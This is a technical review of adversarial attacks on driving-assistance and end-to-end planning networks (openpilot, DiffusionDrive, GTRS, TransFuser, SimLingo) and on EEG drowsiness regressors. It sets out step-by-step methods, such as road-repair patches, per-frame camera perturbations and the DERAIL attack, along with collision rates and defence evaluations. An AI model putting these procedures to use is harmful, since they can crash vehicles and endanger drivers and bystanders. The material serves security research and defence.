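In version 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019, the network predicts three lines: the left lane marking, the right lane marking and a path for the car. Each line has 192 points, spaced one metre apart. The network gives a position and an uncertainty for every point and a confidence score for every line, for a total of 3 × (2 × 192 + 1) = 1,155 numbers. Its input is the current image plus 512 numbers carried over from the previous image, so earlier images also influence the prediction.

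*Dirty Road Can Attack* describes how this version turns the three lines into steering:

1. Every 50 milliseconds, the software fits a smooth curve to each line. It then averages the predicted path with the middle of the lane, giving more weight to the lines the network is more certain about.
2. A controller simulates the car's motion and chooses the steering angle that best follows this averaged path.
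3. Every 10 milliseconds, the software turns the steering towards the chosen angle, by at most 0.25 degrees.

For following distance, the network predicts the distance and speed of the car ahead. In version 0.8.9, which Zhou and colleagues studied, these are among the network's 6,472 outputs. If the car has radar, a Kalman filter combines the radar's measurements with the network's predictions. A planner then calculates several speed profiles, and the system follows the one with the lowest speed and risk. Safety checks limit acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s².

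### What a single wrong frame can do

Suppose an attack makes the network predict a sharp bend in one frame, so the controller commands a 90-degree turn of the steering wheel. Before the next frame arrives, the wheel can turn by only 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 degrees. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

If the attack keeps working, the car's sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time, because the steering angle changes the car's heading and the heading changes its position. A car with a typical steering ratio of 15 and wheelbase of 2.7 metres would be about 9 centimetres off course after half a second and 70 centimetres after one second.

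Errors in the predicted distance also take time to matter. If an error makes the assisted car accelerate at the maximum of 2 m/s², the gap to the car ahead shrinks by an extra 2.5 millimetres in one frame and an extra 9 metres in three seconds, by which time the assisted car is travelling 6 m/s faster.

An attack on openpilot has to work over many successive frames, and each frame depends on how the car responded to the earlier ones. If the attack pulls the car to the left, the next frame shows the road from further left, and a perturbation computed for the original view may stop working.

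### A patch that looks like a road repair

*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proposed putting the perturbation on the road, as stains on what looks like a repair patch. In preliminary tests, the attack made a lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. The same team developed the attack further in *Dirty Road Can Attack*.

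The attacker has white-box access to openpilot and records one normal drive along the target road. The patch is computed from this recording as follows:

1. Convert each recorded frame to a view from above and draw the current patch on the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match where the car would be after the steering so far, and convert it back to the camera's view.
3. Run openpilot on the new frame and use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate its next position. Repeat for the remaining frames.
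4. Adjust the patch so that it bends the predicted path further in the chosen direction, and start again.

The attack bends the path because the steering angle is hard to optimise directly. The controller's calculations are generally not differentiable, so they don't provide the gradient the attacker needs.

Several restrictions make the patch look harmless. It is grey with lighter stains, which cover at most half of its surface in the main tests and are always darker than the lane markings. The patch is 5.4 metres wide, while a standard US highway lane is 3.6 metres wide, so the attacker redraws any lane markings it covers in the same place.

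The researchers measure lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car's path with the patch and its path without it. An attack succeeds if the deviation reaches 0.735 metres on highways or 0.285 metres on local roads within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's average reaction time. These thresholds are the distances from the side of a centred car, about 2.1 metres wide, to the lane marking.

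### Lane-centring results by type of test

| Test | What openpilot received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed video, 80 cases | Recorded frames with the patch drawn in, adjusted to the car's simulated movement | Left the lane in 97.5–100% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | Images from a stationary openpilot camera | Chose to steer 24.5° left, compared with 0.9° right without the patch |
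| Driving simulator | Simulated images with a 70-metre patch | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry on a little-used road at 28 mph | False lane predictions recorded in the simulator, with no patch on the road | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 0 of 10 without the attack |

The researchers did not drive a real car over a real patch in any of these tests because they had no access to a private test track. The printed-road test showed that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. The same patch worked from 45 camera positions and under 12 lighting conditions. But the brightest condition matched midday on an overcast day, and bright sunlight is about a hundred times brighter.

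The Camry test shows that wrong lane predictions can make a real car leave its lane without its safety systems stopping it. The lane departure warning did not activate because it used the same false predictions. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. The researchers suggest that the manufacturer made the braking very conservative to avoid false alarms. It may also respond less readily to cardboard boxes than to a car.

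On replayed video, the attack worked better with longer patches. The table compares it with two simpler attacks over the same length of road. One optimises the patch for many views of a single frame but does not account for how the car moves in response. The other uses false white lane lines and is a more powerful version of a method that researchers at Tencent used against Tesla's Autopilot on a road without markings.

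| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that accounts for the car's movement | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch optimised for a single frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| False lane lines | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Accounting for the car's movement matters most for short patches, which have less time to work. A 36-metre patch would be difficult to lay unnoticed, but the attacker doesn't have to cover the whole area. An attack using eight separate pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, still succeeded in 94% of cases. Judging by videos of adhesive road patches, the researchers estimate that two people could lay each piece in 5 to 10 seconds.

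Patches computed for one version of openpilot worked on two others 63% of the time on average. This rate is far higher than in Deng and colleagues' tests on steering networks, perhaps because the patch is large and successive versions of one product are similar.

In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch took effect, even for the most visible version. The car leaves the lane about 0.9 seconds after it starts to drift, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react is too late. However, 2.5 seconds is an average, and a driver who already has both hands on the wheel might correct the steering sooner.

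### Defences for lane centring

The five defences tested alter the image before it reaches the network: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, random noise, median blurring and an autoencoder trained on driving images. On replayed video, each could reduce the attack's success rate, but only at settings that also made openpilot leave its lane without an attack. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. These defences are designed to remove faint, pixel-level noise, so they are poorly suited to removing a pattern several metres wide.

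A car could also compare the predicted lane with a detailed map and use the difference as a residual, as in the industrial detectors. The researchers suggested this but didn't test it. The detection threshold would have to allow for errors in the car's estimated position, and someone would have to keep the map up to date for every road.

### Estimating distance with one camera

A single camera can estimate distance indirectly, because a car looks smaller when it is further away. If the camera's focal length is F pixels and the car ahead is W metres wide, the car's image is w = FW/D pixels wide at a distance of D metres. With F = 1,000 and W = 1.8, the image is 90 pixels wide at 20 metres and 30 pixels wide at 60 metres. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.2 metres when the car is 20 metres away and about 2 metres when it is 60 metres away.

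openpilot's network learns to predict the distance from examples instead of using this formula, so an attacker doesn't have to change the car's apparent size. Altering the pixels within its outline can be enough. This gives the attacker the most room at close range, because a car at 20 metres covers nine times as many pixels as one at 60 metres.

An overestimated distance makes the system brake later. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s behind another at 15 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², slowing to the other car's speed uses up 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 14.3 metres of the gap. The system starts to brake when it estimates the gap at 30 metres:

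- If the estimate is correct, it starts to brake 3 seconds before a collision would occur, and the gap shrinks to 15.7 metres.
- If the estimate is 15 metres too high, it starts at a true gap of 15 metres, with only 1.5 seconds left, and the gap shrinks to 0.7 metres.
- If the estimate is 16 metres too high, the cars collide.

Overestimating the gap by e metres shortens the time available for braking by e/v seconds, where v is the speed at which the gap closes. The driver may not be able to compensate. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who notices at 30 metres that the car isn't braking, and takes 2.5 seconds to react, has 5 metres left, but even hard braking at 8 m/s² would need 6.25 metres.

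### Distance errors on recorded video

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far several attacks shift openpilot's predictions of the distance to the car ahead. The attacks altered the area around that car in highway videos. Because the videos were recorded, the predictions had no effect on the driving.

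When the car ahead was within 20 metres, random noise increased the predicted distance by 0.3 metres on average, while the single-step attack FGSM increased it by 18.3 metres. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, added 34.5 metres, and CAP-Attack, developed by Zhou and colleagues, added 29.6 metres.

The ranking was different for a network that detects stop signs. Random noise reduced its main detection score to 70%, while Auto-PGD left it at 95%. An attack that works well on a regression model may therefore do little against a detector, and vice versa.

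The next table shows the average error in metres with each defence. A plus sign means the car ahead seems further away than it is, and a minus sign means it seems closer.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 | +8.5 | +29.6 | +6.8 |
| Median blurring | +25.6 | +2.2 | +25.6 | +2.0 |
| Fewer colour levels | +28.9 | +0.9 | +28.2 | +0.6 |
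| Random resizing, padding or noise | +5.0 | −21.3 | +4.7 | −21.4 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +5.8 | +1.5 | +4.9 | +0.8 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | +5.0 | −3.8 | +8.4 | −4.1 |

Random changes to the image work well at close range but make a car 70 metres away seem about 50 metres away, which could cause unnecessary braking. The diffusion model, which reconstructs a clean image from the attacked one, takes one to two seconds per image, but openpilot needs a prediction every 0.05 seconds.

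Chen and colleagues favour adversarial training, which adds no delay once the network is trained. They warn that it reduces accuracy at long range, based on an average error of −43 metres for images with random noise at 60 to 80 metres. That figure may be a fluke or a misprint, because the same network's average errors at that range were below 1.5 metres for all three stronger attacks.

A more serious reason to doubt the benefit of adversarial training here is that Chen and colleagues appear to have drawn the training and test images from the same collection of attacked images, computed before retraining. The test therefore leaves out new attacks on the retrained network. Attacks of this kind still succeeded against Deng and colleagues' steering networks. The averages in the table can also hide large errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

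### Attacking the distance while the car is driving

An attack on a moving car has to be ready before the next frame arrives. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker has installed malware on the openpilot device, or can otherwise change the camera images as they come in. Their attack waits until the car is within about two to three seconds of the car ahead and moving faster than it. It then does the following for each frame:

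1. Find the car ahead in the image.
2. Identify the pixels within its outline that most affect the predicted distance.
3. Take the perturbation from the previous frame, move and resize it to fit the car's new position, and improve it slightly.

Reusing the previous perturbation saves time because the attack doesn't have to start from scratch 20 times a second. The attack also raises the predicted distance gradually, since a sudden jump would be easier to detect.

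Auto-PGD was the stronger attack on Chen and colleagues' recorded video but the weaker one in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, because there it had time for only five steps per frame. It caused a collision in 53.4% of the simulated runs, while Zhou and colleagues' own attack caused one in every run.

The attack's effect also varied between tests on recorded video. For cars 20 to 40 metres away, Zhou and colleagues report an average overestimate of 16.2 metres, but Chen and colleagues report 6.7 metres for the same method and video source. The two groups probably used different clips or settings.

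Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a Lexus with openpilot 0.8.9. While the car was parked 10 to 50 metres behind another, the attack changed the predicted distance by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, they ran two copies of the network and gave the attacked images only to the copy that didn't control the car. That copy's distance predictions were 15.3 metres too high on average.

In the only road test where the attack could affect the driving, the Lexus approached a dummy car at 28 mph. The dummy was a frame of plastic pipes with a photograph of a car's rear, and two small robots moved it. Without the attack, openpilot slowed down and followed at a safe distance. With the attack, the Lexus hit the dummy even though the emergency braking system was active, and the warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. Zhou and colleagues give no success rate for this test,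 so it does not establish how likely such a collision is.

Radar reduced the error but didn't prevent collisions in the simulations. The Kalman filter averages the camera and radar estimates, so part of the camera's error remains. The attack also keeps its changes small enough for the filter to treat them as ordinary noise. Filtering the images with JPEG compression or fewer colour levels reduced the attack's success only at settings that made openpilot drive dangerously even without an attack.

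Replacing the live video with a recording is a cruder attack, similar to the replay attacks on water plants. When the start of the recording matched the live view almost perfectly, the attack caused a collision in 95.1% of simulated runs. But a simulated driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the attack began prevented every collision.

A physical patch could change the predicted distance without malware, and earlier researchers had put a large printed one on the back of a truck. When Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people an image of such a patch, 80% said they would take over driving. None said they would after watching videos of the two least visible versions of the digital attack.

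### How often a wrong prediction becomes a collision

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that errors in perception rarely stay isolated, because planning and control use the network's output with little human oversight. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some successful attacks on a model didn't make the vehicle fail, mainly because the attacks didn't account for physical properties of the vehicle, such as its limits on acceleration and steering. Both views can be right, since a wrong distance estimate can reach the planner without lasting long enough to cause a crash.

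Few studies could settle how often attacks cause the whole vehicle to fail. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed their search to 1,125 candidate papers but found only 21 highly relevant to such attacks.

Zhou and colleagues tested openpilot in simulation. Each percentage in the table is the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a collision.

| Safety measures in the simulation | Zhou and colleagues' attack | Auto-PGD | Random noise |
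|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53.4% | 0.7% |
| Driver, with emergency braking switched off or using the attacked images | 82.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver, with emergency braking using its own camera | 48.7% | 0% | 0% |

Timing made an even bigger difference. When Zhou and colleagues launched their own attack at random moments, for between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, only 3.5% of runs ended in a collision, even with no driver or emergency braking to intervene. They computed the perturbations the same way, but most of these attacks either came when no car was close enough to hit or ended too soon.

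Emergency braking with an independent camera prevented about half of the collisions. It activated in every run but often too late, because the attack had changed the car's speed and distance only gradually. Zhou and colleagues had checked that the simulated braking system prevented collisions without an attack, but only at speeds of up to 58 km/h. The attacks took place at about 97 km/h, so the system may have been less effective at that speed.

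These simulations also help explain why an attacker with access to the car's software might alter images instead of sending false commands. When emergency braking shared openpilot's camera, false acceleration commands caused a collision in 20.3% of runs, compared with 82.6% for altered images. The altered images also misled the braking system, whereas false commands did not affect its camera input.

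The results depend heavily on how the simulated driver behaves. The driver brakes 2.5 seconds after a warning, unexpected acceleration or a visible disturbance on openpilot's screen. By default, a disturbance counts as visible if it changes the pixels by more than 15% on average. Lowering this threshold to 1% reduced the attack's success rate from 82.6% to 20.4%, and lowering it to 0.5% reduced the rate to zero. A real driver who is watching the road instead of the screen might not notice the disturbance.

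## Planned trajectories in end-to-end driving systems

Newer end-to-end driving networks predict the path a car should follow over the next few seconds, not just a steering angle. The path is a list of waypoints, each giving the car's position, and sometimes its heading, at one future moment. Eight waypoints, each with two coordinates and a heading, make 24 numbers. A controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attack can bend the path, stretch it or cut it short, so an analyst needs a measure of the harm each change does.

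### Measuring the damage to a path

Displacement error is the average distance between the predicted waypoints and a reference path. The reference is usually the path that an expert driver took. To isolate the effect of an attack, it can instead be the path predicted from the clean image:

(1/T) Σ ‖p̃ₜ − pₜ‖₂

Here pₜ and p̃ₜ are the predicted positions at step t without and with the attack, and T is the number of steps. This measure does not depend on the car's surroundings. Moving every waypoint two metres forward gives the same value as moving it two metres to the left, although only the second may put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

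The collision rate is the share of test scenes in which the car hits something if it follows the planned path. Driving scores combine collisions with other faults. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, uses the PDM score:

PDM score = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of the rest)

The first two factors are 0 or 1, so a single collision that is the car's fault reduces the scene's score to zero. The rest covers progress, time to collision, comfort and driving in the right direction.

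Researchers who use the driving simulator CARLA often score a driving system by multiplying the percentage of the route it completes by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

### Predicting a path or choosing one

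Some planners regress the waypoints directly. TransFuser, which combines cameras with a laser scanner, predicts the step from each waypoint to the next. Regression works poorly when there are several good answers, because it averages them. If half the drivers in the training data pass a parked lorry on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest squared error leads into the lorry.

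Other planners avoid this by choosing from a set of candidate paths. They convert the camera images into a map of features seen from above, score every candidate with a neural network that uses these features, and output the highest-scoring one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners. DiffusionDrive adjusts 20 candidates in two steps and then scores them. The other three, all versions of GTRS, choose from thousands of fixed paths. GTRS-DP scores them by how well they imitate human driving, while GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict collisions and other safety problems. None of the four then checks the chosen path against obstacle positions.

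### How the decision boundary comes back

A small perturbation usually changes a path predicted by regression only slightly. If a planner instead picks from fixed candidates, its output stays the same until another candidate scores higher, and then the whole path changes at once. Suppose "follow the car ahead" scores 5.0 and "accelerate past it" scores 4.6. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.19 and raises the second by 0.19 doesn't change the path, but shifting each by 0.21 makes the car accelerate.

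The tie between the two scores is a decision boundary like a classifier's. If a perturbation changes the features by d, and each score changes by at most L·d, a lead of m can shrink by at most 2Ld. A switch therefore requires

d > m/(2L)

Bouzidi and colleagues prove only that this condition is necessary for a switch, although they present it as sufficient. The perturbation also has to push the two scores in the right directions.

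When a planner selects from a set of candidate paths, an analyst can tell whether the output changed without a success threshold, but still needs one to tell whether the change matters. With thousands of candidates, an attack may only switch the choice to a path a few centimetres to the side. DiffusionDrive falls between selection and regression because it also adjusts its candidates using the camera features, so an attack can shift a path as well as change which one is selected.

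### DERAIL

DERAIL, an attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, has white-box access and alters only the front camera's image. It uses 20 steps of PGD and can change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

Picking the highest score gives the attacker no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the scores leaves the chosen path the same. DERAIL therefore replaces the choice with an average of all candidates, weighted by

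exp(βℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ)

where ℓᵥ is the score of candidate v. A larger β puts more of the weight on the leader. This average path changes smoothly with the image, so the attacker can push it in a dangerous direction and then check which path the real planner chooses.

The attack rewards three kinds of movement: driving far forward without steering, moving sideways, and braking abruptly. These aims partly conflict. In a separate test, dropping the braking term increased the collision rate for three of the four planners. Without the sideways term, DiffusionDrive left the road in 3.8% of scenes instead of 40.5%. An attacker therefore has some control over how the car fails, through the choice of terms.

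| Planner | Candidates | PDM score | Drop in score | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 → 0.37 | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 → 0.22 | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

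GTRS-Dense, which has the most candidates, lost the least performance under attack. This result conflicts with Bouzidi and colleagues' argument that a dense set of candidates helps the attacker because many of them have similar scores. The candidates that score closest to the safe path may be near-copies of it, although the model's safety predictions could also have limited the loss.

They also report a 100% success rate on every planner, but this figure means little because any drop in the score counts as a success. In a test on a single recorded drive, a patch of random colours also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although it lowered the planner's score by only 0.01%.

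For comparison, DP-Attacker, which maximises the planner's training loss within the same perturbation budget, lowered the scores by 16% to 45%. An attack that only maximised the change in image features had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, so large changes inside the network don't necessarily make the planner choose a dangerous candidate trajectory.

DERAIL also works as a patch pasted onto the image of a car 5 to 10 metres ahead, covering half the car's height and half its width. These patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Dense's from 0.7% to 2.9%. The figures may overstate the attack's effectiveness because each patch was computed for one drive and tested on the same scenes. The patches were not printed or tested on a real car.

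Perturbations computed on one version of GTRS had a modest effect on the other versions, and almost none carried over between GTRS and DiffusionDrive. Filtering the images gave GTRS little protection. Smoothing protected DiffusionDrive more, reducing its drop in score from 58% to 33%.

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a geometric check that rejects dangerous paths after the scoring step, but they didn't test one. The check would need to know where the obstacles are, and it could also fail if it got this information from the attacked camera. In the openpilot simulations, emergency braking often failed when it used the same attacked images.

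### Adversarial Flow Matching

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make the altered image look natural. They attacked TransFuser and SimLingo. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to turn images and instructions into driving actions. Both systems contain a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other.

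The attacker has grey-box access, meaning partial knowledge of the model. In this case, they can compute gradients through the target's transformer but don't know the parts that plan the path. The attack works as follows:

1. Compress the camera image and convert it to the noise from which a flow-matching model, a type of image generator, would produce it.
2. Slightly change this noise and the direction in which the generator moves from noise to image.
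3. Generate the altered image in one step and run it through the target's transformer.
4. Adjust both changes so that the transformer's features differ more from the clean ones, especially in the lower part of the image, where the road is. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 rounds.

The perturbation budget is 0.03 for each of the two changes. It applies inside the generator, so it doesn't directly limit how much a pixel can change. Zeng and colleagues instead measure how similar the images look.

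On recorded scenes, Adversarial Flow Matching moved TransFuser's waypoints by an average of 3.7 metres in complex traffic and 4.9 metres in ordinary traffic. It moved SimLingo's by 3.4 metres in daytime scenes and 3.0 metres at night. An attack counted as successful if the path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. The success rate against TransFuser was 69% in complex traffic and 88% in ordinary traffic, and against SimLingo it was 87% in daytime scenes and 86% at night. PGD succeeded more often against SimLingo, with a rate of 95% in daytime scenes, but altered the images more visibly. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.80, compared with 0.96 for Adversarial Flow Matching.

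Zeng and colleagues say that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer. This applies to their transfer tests, in which the attacker computes the image on one model and uses it on the other. When the image was computed on SimLingo and used on TransFuser, the success rate was 12.8%. In the other direction it was 46.7%, but all six attacks they compared had success rates between 45% and 51%, including one that had rarely worked on TransFuser itself. SimLingo may therefore have been sensitive to almost any change in those images.

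### When the car acts on the wrong path

The results so far come from open-loop tests, in which the planner's output does not affect its next image. NAVSIM simulates how a car would follow the planned path, and Bouzidi and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation. But the planner never receives a new image from where the path has taken the car, so it cannot correct the error or make it worse.

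Zeng and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests of SimLingo in CARLA, on ten routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. They attacked one frame in every ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route. The table compares these tests with the open-loop results for daytime scenes.

| Attack | Open loop: shift | Open loop: success rate | Closed loop: route completed | Closed loop: off-road rate | Closed loop: routes where the car got stuck |
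|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.8 m | 95% | 23% | 16% | 70% |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 3.4 m | 87% | 17% | 40% | 60% |
| FGSM | 2.6 m | 79% | 42% | 15% | 70% |
| PerC-AL (colour changes) | 2.2 m | 71% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 1.7 m | 60% | 5% | 19% | 70% |
| NCF (natural-looking colour changes) | 1.0 m | 32% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

NCF, the weakest attack in the open-loop test, stopped the car at the start of every route. A path that is a metre too short may look like a small error on a recorded image, but it can leave a car stuck, because the next image is nearly the same if the car doesn't move. Zeng and colleagues consider stopping less serious than driving off the road, which is reasonable for a car waiting at the start of a route but less so for one that stops on a motorway.

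Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking. The attack is much too slow for live use, since each altered image takes about 6.7 seconds to compute and a real camera delivers ten frames in well under a second. The researchers suggest altering only a few important frames or preparing printed patches, but they tested neither on a real car.

Sahu and colleagues tested TransFuser and a similar system, InterFuser, in CARLA with attackers who neither know the models nor query them. The first attack blurs the image, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second adds ghost objects by changing each colour value by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps, and the third adds coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The blur and the strips are closer to camera faults than to adversarial perturbations, because the attacker doesn't compute them to mislead a particular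 model. All three attacks affect the cameras but not the laser scanner.

The table shows the driving scores, with the ghost objects at 8 brightness steps and the interference at its strongest setting.

| System and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser (100 without an attack), blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| TransFuser, ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
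| TransFuser, interference | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| InterFuser (74.2 without an attack), blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| InterFuser, ghost objects | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| InterFuser, interference | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Blurring about two frames a second was enough to make TransFuser hit two vehicles. The other results are erratic, partly because they all come from one 1,130-metre route, where a single collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60. InterFuser scored higher under some attacks than without one. Its safety controller makes it drive cautiously, and in the run without an attack it ran out of time before finishing the route.

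All the driving in these three studies was simulated. Bouzidi and colleagues used photographs of real roads, while the other two groups used computer-generated images. Sahu and colleagues also simulated the sound and interference in software. Realistic closed-loop tests are difficult because they need the image that the car's camera would have captured from its new position. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) creates these images with an image generator, so it can test planners trained on real photographs. The attack is another vehicle that follows a dangerous path rather than altered pixels.

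### Detecting an attacked image

Sahu and colleagues also developed a detector, AD², which looks for inconsistencies between images. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping fields of view. One part of the network compares images from different cameras, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector then labels the current images as clean or identifies which of the three attacks was used.

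The detector was trained on 11,210 examples from one CARLA route. When tested on 4,450 examples from another, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Each decision took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames, and the detector doesn't have to wait for further images. An older detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate and took 0.26 milliseconds.

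A perfect score on 1,780 clean examples is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce one false alarm every 30 seconds. The detector had also seen all three attacks in training. Two methods trained only on clean images detected the blur perfectly but missed every image with ghost objects, so AD² may need training examples of an attack to detect it.

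The test didn't include attackers who know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require extremely precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally and could adjust until the detector labels the image as clean. The researchers also tested AD² only on recorded frames. They suggest that the car could switch to a simpler system that parks it after an alarm, but they haven't tested whether this would happen in time to prevent a crash.

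## Drowsiness and reaction time estimated from EEG

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into a command or an estimate of the user's state. Most attacks on BCIs target classifiers, such as spellers that choose a letter, but some BCIs output a number instead. *EEG-Based User Reaction Time Estimation Using Riemannian Geometry Features* (Wu, Lance and colleagues, 2017) mentions models that estimate a driver's drowsiness and others that let a person move a cursor continuously. *Anchoring Motion, Refining Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that decodes hand movements.

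In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time, in what they describe as the first study of attacks on EEG regression. A drowsiness monitor can urge the driver to take a break, though it doesn't control the car. Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an accident by making the monitor underestimate how drowsy a driver is.

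### From brain waves to a score

EEG electrodes pick up the small voltages produced when large groups of nerve cells fire together. The signal from each electrode is a mixture of oscillations, which researchers divide into frequency bands. The theta band runs from 4 to about 7 cycles per second (Hz), and the alpha band from about 7 to 13 Hz. The power in a band measures how strong its oscillations are, and grows with the square of their amplitude.

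A model that uses band powers needs far fewer inputs than one that uses the raw signal. Thirty seconds of EEG from 30 electrodes, sampled 250 times per second, contain 225,000 voltages, while the average theta and alpha power at each electrode give 60 numbers in total.

These numbers are only rough indicators. *Driver Drowsiness Estimation from EEG Signals Using Online Weighted Adaptation Regularization* (Wu, Lawhern and colleagues, 2017) found a strong correlation between theta power and drowsiness in an example driver, but Wu, Lance and colleagues found only small correlations between reaction time and the power in either band. EEG also picks up eye movements and blinks, whose signals are 10 to 100 times as strong as brain activity, according to *SpecBraM* (2026).

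*A regression method for EEG-based cross-dataset fatigue detection* argues that drowsiness suits regression because it develops gradually. A classifier that labels every driver above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as drowsy would treat drivers at 0.55 and 0.95 alike but separate those at 0.45 and 0.55. A regression model preserves the size of these differences, and an operator can choose the warning threshold without retraining it.

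### Drivers in a simulator and people watching a circle

The driving data come from 16 people who each drove a real vehicle on a moving platform, surrounded by a virtual scene of a straight, empty highway. They drove at 100 km/h for 60 to 90 minutes in the afternoon, when people tend to be sleepy. Every 5 to 10 seconds the simulator made the car drift out of its lane, and the driver had to steer back as quickly as possible. One person's data were faulty, which left 15 drivers with about 1,000 samples each.

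Wu, Lawhern and colleagues describe how to convert a driver's response time τ, in seconds, into a drowsiness score:

y = max{0, (1 − e^−(τ−1)) / (1 + e^−(τ−1))}

A response within one second gives a score of 0. Two seconds give 0.46, three give 0.76 and five give 0.96. Averaging the scores over 90 seconds smooths out random variation. The score therefore measures slow responses, which may have causes other than drowsiness.

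The second dataset comes from a psychomotor vigilance task, a standard test of sustained attention. Seventeen students watched a white circle on a smartphone and tapped the screen as soon as the circle began to fill with red. The next circle started to fill after a random pause of 2 to 10 seconds. Each student completed 465 to 843 trials over several sessions. The model had to predict the reaction time from the EEG.

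Wu, Lance and colleagues used the same data but excluded one student whose average reaction time was 2.14 seconds, more than twice anyone else's. They suspected a recording fault. Meng and colleagues list all 17 students and mention no exclusion.

On each dataset, they attacked ridge regression, a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. In the within-subject tests, they trained a model on 90% of one person's samples and tested it on the rest. In the cross-subject tests, they trained it on everyone else and tested it on the person left out, which is closer to using a monitor on a new driver.

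### Adapting the Carlini-Wagner attack

Against a classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's size plus a multiple of a penalty. If Zₖ is the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants and the other classes have scores Zᵢ, the penalty is

max{maxᵢ Zᵢ − Zₖ, −λ}

This penalty falls as the wrong class gains on its strongest rival, and stops falling once that class leads by λ.

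Deng and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison of steering models. They held that it relies on a decision boundary and on the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, and so cannot be adapted to regression. But it needs only a penalty that tells the attacker how far the output still is from the goal. Meng and colleagues replace the gap between class scores with the gap between the current output and a chosen value. Their version, CW-R, minimises

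‖x′ − x‖₂ + c · max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0}

where x′ is the altered input and t is the desired increase in the output. The second term is a hinge penalty, which falls in a straight line until the output has risen by t and is zero from then on. If the clean prediction is 0.37 and t is 0.2, an output of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.12, and any output of 0.57 or more has none.

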